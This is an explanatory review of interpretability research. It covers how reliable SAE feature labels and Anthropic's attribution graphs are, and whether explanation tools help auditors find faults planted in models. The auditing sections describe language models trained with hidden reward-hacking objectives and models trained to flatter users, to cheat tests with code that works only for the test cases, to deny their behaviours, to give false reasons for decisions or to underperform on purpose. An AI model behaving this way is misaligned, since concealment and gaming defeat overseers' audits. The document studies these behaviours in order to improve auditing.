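The best defence is a finding that researchers can confirm without trusting the label. Kantamneni and colleagues report negative results but list three earlier successes. SAE features helped researchers find and remove bias in a classifier, identify undesirable features in a model trained to predict people's preferences, and stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when few training examples were available. In the first case, a researcher can measure the classifier's bias before and after removing the features, so the result holds even if some labels were inaccurate. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that each success concerned a single example and that the comparisons with simpler methods varied in rigour. Audits of models with planted faults can provide a similar check, because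 the experimenters know which faults they planted.

These successes support using labels to decide what to investigate. A wrong label then wastes some time, but a later test exposes it. The same label can do much more harm when a team uses it as the final evidence that a model is safe.

### Whether readers know when a label is wrong

No published study appears to have compared people's confidence in their reading of SAE feature labels with how often they are right. Researchers therefore don't know whether, or how much, specialists over-trust the labels. The evidence above shows that labels can be misleading, but a reader who expects this may be properly cautious.

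*Explanations that Transfer* came closest to measuring overconfidence. Its five experts answered on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", which records some of their certainty. But the researchers averaged the experts' answers before scoring them, which tends to cancel individual mistakes. They report how well the averages separated active from inactive passages, but not how often an expert who answered "definitely" was wrong. The ratings by the two SAE researchers in *From Input to Output* don't show this either, because the two rated how plausible an interpretation seemed and made no predictions that could be wrong.

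## What an attribution graph does and does not show

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model may have reached a particular output. Most of its nodes are labelled features, and its edges are estimated influences between them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented its version in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later, Anthropic released free software for making such graphs, which "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took, according to its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

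### Replacing part of the model

A language model contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, the transcoder has only a few features active at a time, and the researchers choose its size and sparsity. Unlike an SAE, it learns to produce the MLP layers' outputs instead of reconstructing an activation. Their largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

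The resulting replacement model is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because the researchers kept only those on which the original model predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%.

The researchers correct the copy for each prompt they study by adding error terms, the differences between the transcoder's outputs and the original model's. They also freeze the attention patterns that the original model produced on that prompt. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output, but this isn't evidence that it works the same way, because the error terms make up any difference by definition.

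Error terms have no readable meaning and no inputs in the graph. Haiku refused one scrambled-letter prompt that asked for malware, but the graph could not show what led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. This is a serious gap for safety researchers, who often need to understand how models respond to unusual prompts.

Freezing attention leaves out more of the explanation. In one example, Haiku correctly picks B from three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to a feature that fires on text after "(B)". It does not show how the model identified B as the right option, because that depended on attention.

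### Influences for one prompt

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active only if that input exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a feature labelled "say Austin" receives 2.0 from "Texas", 1.5 from "say a capital" and 0.5 from an error term, for a total of 4.0. If the feature's threshold is 2.5, removing "Texas" would switch it off, because the remaining input would be 2.0. A reader might expect the removal only to halve the feature's activation.

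An attribution graph normally omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive, which requires adding them to the graph by hand.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The software therefore ranks nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and keeps those that account for roughly 80% of it. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them to keep graphs readable. *Circuit Tracing* gives figures for one prompt at several node thresholds:

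| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or nodes the software removed. Other researchers have adopted the two default percentage thresholds for quite different models, such as the image generators in *DifFRACT* (2026).

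Researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles into boxes called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a method that reduces the work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

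Grouping can hide features that don't fit neatly. In a graph for a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, one supernode includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups were or how much of the output their simplified diagrams explained. The completeness scores above therefore apply to the larger graphs, not to the simplified diagrams that most readers will look at first.

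### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have identified the state and then its capital, or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so it supports both explanations.

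The researchers tested the two-step path by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

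The second test could easily have failed, because replacing the Texas features with California ones should not have produced Sacramento if Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The result is good evidence that features for a state can determine the answer. It does not show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the direct connections, or whether Haiku takes both steps for other cities.

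### How demanding the interventions are

Tests are almost certain to confirm some of a graph's predictions. The researchers keep attention frozen during the tests, so suppressing a feature changes the features it directly feeds, through the same connections they used to draw the edges. Ameisen and colleagues write that researchers get such effects "for free". If the "Texas" feature weakens when researchers suppress "Dallas", that may add little evidence for the graph, depending on which layers they altered. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

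The researchers also had some freedom to make a test succeed. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they mostly checked only whether other features moved in the expected direction. But Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

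In one arithmetic example, an intervention contradicted an appealing explanation. Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers suppressed features for the final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. If that explanation were right, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. In similar tests on three image generators, *DifFRACT* reports median correlations between 0.57 and 0.69. But when Ameisen and colleagues altered the original model and the corrected copy in the same way, the two diverged more with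 each later layer, so long chains of influence are less reliable than short ones.

### Useful insight for about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure reflects their own judgement of how useful the graphs were and is not a measure of how many were accurate. They describe the published examples as success cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

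They also warn that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and its method would find such a mechanism one time in four and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of danger falls only to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 7.7\%$$

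The detection rate here is invented, since nobody has measured a real one for attribution graphs.

### Features near the cutoff

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested how well graphs predict which features change after an intervention. The tests used small Pythia models with TopK sparse autoencoders, in which only a fixed number of features can be active at once. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard graph misses these changes because it assumes the same features stay active.

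For example, suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score to 2.8. The standard graph predicts that the second feature will weaken from 3 to 2.8, but it drops to zero, and the third feature rises from zero to 2.9.

On Li's error scale, 0 means a perfect prediction and 1 means a prediction no better than assuming that nothing will change. In the main test, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739 when Li removed a feature completely. The error was 0.121 for an alternative that applies the predicted changes to every score and then selects the top features again. When Li weakened a feature by only 10%, the standard graph's error was 0.017. Its error was also small (0.075) for complete removal with SAEs that keep every positive score, because their features turn on and off without a jump.

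Predicting the features more accurately did not lead to more accurate predictions of the model's output. On a subject-verb agreement task, predictions of the change in output based on the standard graph's predicted activations were off by an average of 0.146, compared with 0.285 for the alternative's. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237. A graph can therefore be poor at predicting which features an intervention will switch on or off and still be useful for predicting the output.

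Li did not test Anthropic's graphs. The features in those graphs also jump when they cross a threshold, as in the "say Austin" example, but each feature has its own threshold and the number that can be active at once is not fixed. The problem could therefore affect these graphs too, though perhaps less often.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Even if one circuit passes their tests, a different one might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for these alternative circuits in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

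Many parts of this network could compute XOR perfectly on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for each in the network. Both algorithms matched the network's behaviour perfectly under interventions, and each did so in more than one place, so a perfect score on the intervention test did not identify a single explanation.

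Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for any explanation that lets them predict or control the model. Researchers can check an explanation against all four possible XOR inputs, but not against every possible prompt for a language model. Two explanations that agree on every tested prompt might therefore disagree on one that causes harm. The experiment did not involve attribution graphs or show how often this happens in large models.

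Work on language models suggests that the choice of parts also affects the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as MLP layers, were similar even for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. Graphs built from SAE features also vary with the SAE's training run. Li rewrote one SAE's graph using the features of another SAE that differed only in its random seed. This recovered 85% of the original graph (by squared size) with all of the second SAE's features, but 47% with only the active ones. Most of the loss involved features just below the cutoff for being active.

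### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can change a model's output as predicted without revealing how the model normally produces its output. They studied activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's activation on one prompt into its run on another. If the output changes to suit the first prompt, researchers may conclude that the copied part carries the relevant information.

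Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between prompts but has no effect on the output. The second is normally zero but would change the output if it were not. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). A researcher copies from A into B along the diagonal direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two:

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{v} = (0, 1)$$

Here $\sqrt{2}$ is the difference between the two activations along $\mathbf{v}$. The second number is now 1, so the output changes. Neither prompt uses the second number, but this change makes the diagonal look as if it carries the information. Copying the whole activation from A would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged, so comparing the two interventions can expose the illusion.

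Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a real language model on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer did not reduce it (the figure was −8%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) repeats these figures. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method, and they also found a direction elsewhere in the model that further tests supported. Wu and colleagues think Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad.

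Anthropic's interventions are probably less prone to this error. Researchers can find an illusory direction by searching for the one that changes the output most, but a transcoder learns its features by imitating MLP outputs. Still, activations far outside the normal range could also trigger pathways the model does not ordinarily use. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes needed activations that strong when they replaced "Texas" with a place that was not an American state, so those swaps are weaker evidence than the one that produced "Sacramento".

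### Reading a graph and reading a SHAP plot

None of the user studies above tested attribution graphs, so any comparison with how people read SHAP plots is an inference. A SHAP plot divides one prediction among the input variables, and an attribution graph similarly divides each feature's input among earlier features. Both reduce a large calculation to a few named parts and make it easy to tell a causal story.

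A graph may encourage such a story more strongly, because its arrows already look like a sequence of causes. Lindsey and colleagues write that key mechanisms can "pop out" to a trained eye in under ten minutes, although checking them takes longer. Quick recognition is useful if it leads to a test, but a researcher who finds a plausible path through a graph could stop there, as some data scientists did in the 2020 study of SHAP and glass-box plots when they found a reason for a strange spike. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of this kind of research by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks.

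The main advantage of an attribution graph is that interventions can refute its predictions. If suppressing "Texas" and activating "California" had still produced "Austin", the two-step path would have been in serious doubt. A SHAP bar does not predict what will happen if someone changes the variable, as Kumar and colleagues showed, so rerunning the model can disprove a reader's interpretation of the bar but not the bar itself. Intervention tests protect only the people who can run them. Anthropic's free tools let outside researchers do this on models with public weights, but Haiku's weights are not public, so for the Dallas example they have to rely on the interventions that Anthropic chose to report.

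## Whether explanation tools help people find planted faults

Planting a fault in a model gives researchers a known answer to test a tool against. They train the model to go wrong in a particular way, give it to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and see whether the tool helps them find it. Kaur and colleagues did something similar with the false ages in the income data. Anthropic's researchers had no known answer when they tested their graph of the Dallas prompt, because nobody had an independent record of how Haiku finds a state's capital.

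A success rate alone is hard to interpret. The investigators might have found the fault without the tool, or more easily by questioning the model and reading its answers. They might also report faults in models that have none. To judge an audit, researchers therefore need two error rates:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{sound models reported as faulty}}{\text{all sound models}} \qquad \text{false-clearance rate} = \frac{\text{faulty models passed as sound}}{\text{all faulty models}}$$

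Neither the false-clearance rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other, because an investigator can bring the first to zero by reporting every model as faulty and the second to zero by passing every model.

### Dogs on planted backgrounds

The earliest of these experiments used image classifiers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising animals. Participants came from a university mailing list, and over 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, the breeds the model predicted and a saliency map for each prediction. They then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the model was ready to sell.

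One model was sound. The researchers trained another on photographs in which each breed always had the same background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas, so that it could identify the breed from the background alone. Participants also saw a model trained on random labels, a model with a scrambled final layer, and a sound model applied to breeds it had not been trained on. They rejected these three mainly because the predictions were wrong, whatever the maps showed. The background fault is a better test of the maps, because a model with that fault can still name the breeds correctly.

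| Type of saliency map | Average rating, sound model | Average rating, background fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

A gradient map shows how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. With plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad, people clearly preferred the sound model. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher, so those maps did not help them detect the fault.

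Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants did not reject the background model as firmly as the other faulty ones. But everyone saw a saliency map, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the models from the photographs and predictions alone. The test photographs for the background model seem to have had the planted backgrounds too, which could have made people suspicious even without a map.

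### A cue that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a later experiment, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a group without explanations. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned only some of them that the dog classifiers might rely on irrelevant cues.

Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw one of three explanations. One was a SmoothGrad map. Another, TCAV, measured how much the model's output depended on concepts that someone had chosen in advance. The third ranked the training images by their influence on the prediction. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model, and the medians were:

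| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues apply a strict standard, concluding that no explanation was effective without a warning because a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. Unwarned people gave the faulty model a median of 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the three types of explanation, and each difference was statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model's median stayed at 4, so these explanations seem to have made people somewhat better at telling the two models apart. The influential training images also lowered the sound model's median, which looks more like general caution.

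Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. But someone must first choose which concepts TCAV tests, so it can reveal a cue only if that person thought to test for it.

Separate tests without participants show why an unsuspected cue is hard to find with saliency maps. The researchers planted a hospital tag in X-rays and photographs, and counted a model as faulty if adding the tag switched more than 85% of its predictions to the planted category. The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but an engineer who inspected only images without the tag could not see it highlighted.

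The maps also tended to highlight the tag when a sound model had ignored it. For the dog photographs, the researchers compared Integrated Gradients maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical images. The average similarity was 0.79 for faulty models and 0.77 for sound ones. An engineer could therefore easily conclude that a sound model was faulty, although the researchers did not count how many people would make this mistake. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) is more hopeful about some explanations and proposes a measure for comparing how well different types detect unknown cues.

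### Picking a trigger from a list

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A trigger is something in an image that makes the model give a particular wrong answer. For example, a fork in the photograph made the classifier answer "cicada" about 31% of the time. They tested nine tools that produce images designed to provoke a chosen answer. If the images for "cicada" contained fork-like shapes, a person might work out that a fork was the trigger.

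The 1,000 participants formed ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool raised average accuracy above 50%. The group with all nine tools did best, but not significantly better than the best single tools. None of the tools worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans.

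Some correct answers must have been guesses. If people guessed at random whenever they did not recognise a trigger, a score of 50% would mean they recognised only about 43% of the triggers. They also had a list containing the right answer, which nobody has in a real audit. The survey had no group that answered without images, so chance is the only baseline. The classifier always had a trigger, so the survey could not measure false alarms.

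Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained a planted patch. Most did little or no better at locating the patch than an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the classifier.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Researchers have since planted faults in language models, which investigators can also question. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams searched a model for a planted behaviour. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

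The game shows that people can find an objective that a model's trainers tried to hide. It does not give a reliable success rate, because three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%. All four teams also investigated the same model, so another hidden objective might have been much easier or harder to find.

Four teams are too few to establish which tools or kinds of access matter. Suppose three teams could inspect the model's internals, one could not, and only that one failed. If all four were equally likely to fail, a single failure would still be that team's one time in four. Teams also differ in skill, and they can't repeat the search once they know the answer.

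Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that needs no access to the model's internals. The investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information the model does not give as an assistant. In another game from 2025, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The value of looking inside a model may therefore depend on the fault.

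### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

To get more than four attempts, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit the behaviour. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

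| Tools besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the reply's opening words, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
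| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's outputs. Text completion, the most successful, gives the model raw text to continue without the usual chat format.

Tools that read or change activations helped the agent with some models. The five tools of this kind raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger training, the agent did between three and four points worse with these tools than without them. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any type of model.

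These results do not show that reading a model's outputs is inherently better than examining its internals. The output-only techniques improved on ordinary chat only when a second model supplied many varied prompts, while the SAE tool showed the features active on 50 generic questions. If a behaviour appears only in conversations about, say, Russian foreign policy, the relevant features might not be active on the generic questions, so varied prompts might have improved the SAE results too.

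### Clues that the investigator missed

Sheshadri and colleagues call it a "tool-to-agent gap" when a tool produces useful evidence but the investigating agent does no better. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE tool returned a closely related feature, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

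The agent also never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a second model. This helps explain why the technique worked much better when the software generated the prompts automatically.

Other tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. This helped with models that agreed with users' mistakes, where successful runs rose from 17 to 41 out of 64, but successful runs fell from 60 to 37 for a behaviour involving animal welfare. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they did not have, which the agent then pursued.

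SAEs did help in one case, which the researchers chose as an illustration. A model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone but in eight of 16 with SAEs. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two output-only tools.

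The gap might be smaller for people, since a specialist might have recognised that the programming feature mattered, or larger, since a person has less time to read long lists of features. AuditBench tested neither possibility. Sheshadri and colleagues think the choice of supporting software may matter less as agents become more capable.

### Asking the model first

A tool can appear to reveal something hidden when the investigator could have learned it by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by varying whether models were trained to explain their decisions honestly. They trained 720 models, all based on Google's Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule. Each case listed ten facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule used between one and four of them. One set of models learned to give the true reasons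 for a decision, another received no training in giving reasons, and the third learned to give false reasons based on entirely different facts.

Zhong and colleagues showed an AI investigator a model's decisions on ten cases, either alone, with the model's stated reasons, or with the output of one tool. The investigator wrote down the rule it thought the model was following, and a second AI applied that rule to 90 new cases. The researchers measured how many of the model's decisions on those cases the second AI predicted correctly.

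When models gave true reasons for their decisions, asking for those reasons worked at least as well as any tool for examining the model's internals. When the reasons were missing or false, gradient-based tools, which measure how strongly each fact affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with using the ten decisions alone. That is about three or four more correct predictions out of 90. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

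Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that the unsuccessful tools failed because their output depended mostly on which facts appeared in the case and their values. A feature for red cars, for instance, might fire whenever the car is red, whether or not the rule uses colour. Its label would be accurate but would not help anyone predict the decision.

They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

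$$0 \le \text{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^{*}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $\text{Acc}^{*}$ is the best accuracy that any investigator could achieve with the information in brackets. $D$ is the set of decisions already seen, $V$ is the model's stated reasons, and $W$ is the tool's output. The term $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds to $D$ and $V$ about the model's decision $Y$ on a new case $X$. If $V$ already contains the model's whole rule, $I$ is zero and the tool cannot help an ideal investigator. A real investigator might still benefit if the tool presented the same information more clearly.

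Pando and AuditBench both found that SAEs added little, even though one used narrow rules and the other open-ended behaviours. But the investigator in both was an AI, so neither measured what a human specialist could learn from the same features. Zhong and colleagues also used small models, and their investigator had to predict the models' decisions rather than judge whether anything was wrong.

### False alarms and false clearances

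Every model in AuditBench and Pando had something to find, so neither study can provide a false-alarm rate. AuditBench's scoring would not have suited a sound model anyway, because the agent had to make ten guesses and would have suggested ten faults even if the model had none. Models made false confessions after being steered towards honesty, which shows that false alarms are a real risk.

This matters when comparing tools, because a tool could raise the success rate just by making investigators more suspicious. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators audit 1,000 models, of which 50 are faulty:

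| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models reported | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Sound models reported | 95 of 950 | 285 of 950 |
| False-clearance rate | 50% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Reported models that are faulty | 21% | 11% |
| Passed models that are faulty | 2.8% | 2.2% |

A benchmark with only faulty models would show that the tool raised the share of them that investigators reported from 50% to 70%. But the tool also raised the share of sound models they reported from 10% to 30%, so the gap between the two stayed at 40 points. The tool could still be worthwhile if a missed fault does serious harm and a false alarm is easy to check.

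The language-model studies did not measure false clearances either. A miss becomes a false clearance only if the investigator then passes the model as sound. AuditBench's agent missed the planted behaviour in 64.5% of runs with chat alone and 42.0% with the best tool, but it never had the option of clearing a model. In the auditing game, one team in four failed to find the objective, but this does not mean the team declared that there was none.

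The 2022 experiment with dog classifiers comes closest, because it included sound models and asked people whether they would recommend each one. The median ratings put rough limits on how often people passed a faulty model or rejected a sound one. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as passing a model, people without a warning passed the faulty model at least half the time when they saw only predictions, and at most half the time when they also saw an explanation. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as rejecting a model, people in every group rejected the sound model at most half the time. These limits are too wide to show whether the explanations would make an audit safe enough to rely on.

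Even precise rates would apply only to planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that models tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training like theirs changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out.

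## What the studies imply for interpretability teams

Like data scientists who read SHAP plots, researchers who read SAE features and attribution graphs look at a compact display of a very large calculation, usually have no correct answer to check their reading against, and often use popular tools that someone else built. But the researchers also know how the methods work, spend weeks on one model, can change the model and watch what happens, and have colleagues who criticise their conclusions. How far the earlier findings apply to them depends on which of these differences protect people from misreading.

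### Three researchers reading SAE features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, ran the closest existing test. They gave three interpretability researchers, with one to three years of experience, a visual tool for checking automatically written labels on 16,384 SAE features from Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each feature they inspected, the researchers decided whether the labels were good and, if not, what had gone wrong. A feature might fire on unrelated passages, or its labels might miss a spelling pattern or a topic. Two features might also divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated another feature.

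The three researchers took about a minute per feature. Kim and colleagues compared the researchers' judgements with a reference set of 233 features, which one member of the team had labelled with a language model's help over about eight hours. The researchers scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones and equals 1 when every label matches. These trained readers often disagreed with the reference labels, which came from a slower reading of the same evidence and may themselves be wrong.

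A classifier then extended each researcher's judgements to the features they had not inspected. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a rule that used only automatic scores:

| | Automatic scores only | Researchers plus classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy features recognised | 10% | 67–87% |
| Well-explained features recognised | 84% | 55–75% |

The automatic rule passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The researchers caught most of them, but their judgements also led to more good labels being rejected. This looks more like excessive doubt than over-trust, although their task was to look for failures, which would make anyone suspicious. The study did not record how confident the researchers were, so it can't show whether they were well calibrated.

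### Stricter ratings from experts

Another study found that experts were harder to please than beginners. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked 15 people to rate a language model's answers to questions about the parts of two image models, such as what a particular filter detects. The average ratings out of 5 were:

| | Beginners | Intermediate | Experts |
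|---|---|---|---|
| Model that generates faces, overall | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |
| Image classifier, overall | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| Image classifier, trustworthiness | 4.43 | 3.87 | 3.60 |

Chouman and colleagues call the experts' stricter standards appropriate, but strictness alone doesn't make ratings better calibrated. A person who takes half a point off every rating is no better at telling good explanations from bad ones, and nobody tested whether these experts could tell them apart. The experts may have been too harsh. On average, they rated the accuracy of the stated facts at 3.63 and 3.72, yet an automatic check found that over 94% of answers quoted the stored figures correctly. The check covered only quoted values, so the experts may have objected to something else.

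The averages are also unreliable. Nine people rated each model's explanations, so each level of expertise may have had only about three raters per model. The raters also agreed poorly. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to the experts' consistent strictness, but raters also disagreed about which qualities of the explanations were best. Their agreement on that ranking was 0.26 for one model and 0.08 for the other, where 1 means identical rankings.

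*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reports a similar difference between novices and experts, though it was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science students answered questions about displays that included circuit traces, and experience was not significantly related to accuracy. But even the novices got 95% right, so experience could have improved accuracy only slightly.

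### Which differences probably matter

Knowing how a method works seems to give only modest protection against overconfidence. More experienced data scientists read SHAP plots somewhat better in the 2020 survey, but experts did no better than novices in the later Titanic exercise. Neuroscientists resisted irrelevant brain facts in explanations within their own field. An interpretability researcher may likewise resist irrelevant technical detail and still misjudge what a feature does in a model nobody fully understands.

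Nobody has measured how weeks of work on one model affect a researcher's judgement. More time should help if she uses it to collect evidence that could contradict her first interpretation. If she uses it to collect reasons for that interpretation, Koehler's account of explanation implies that she could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Interpretability researchers can run interventions, which is the best reason to expect them to do better. Interactivity alone is not enough, since practitioners with interactive dashboards were no more accurate than those with static plots. An intervention helps when the researcher has decided beforehand which result would count against her interpretation. One of the three researchers in the DECODE study asked for a similar test, typing in new text to see whether the feature fired, because the fixed examples could not settle the question.

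Critical colleagues probably help too, but the measured benefit is small. The three researchers agreed moderately well (0.48 to 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On the 33 features that more than one of them had labelled, a majority vote changed 21 individual labels, for a net gain of nine correct ones. Pooling their work improved the overall results much more, mainly because it replaced the classifier's guesses with human judgements.

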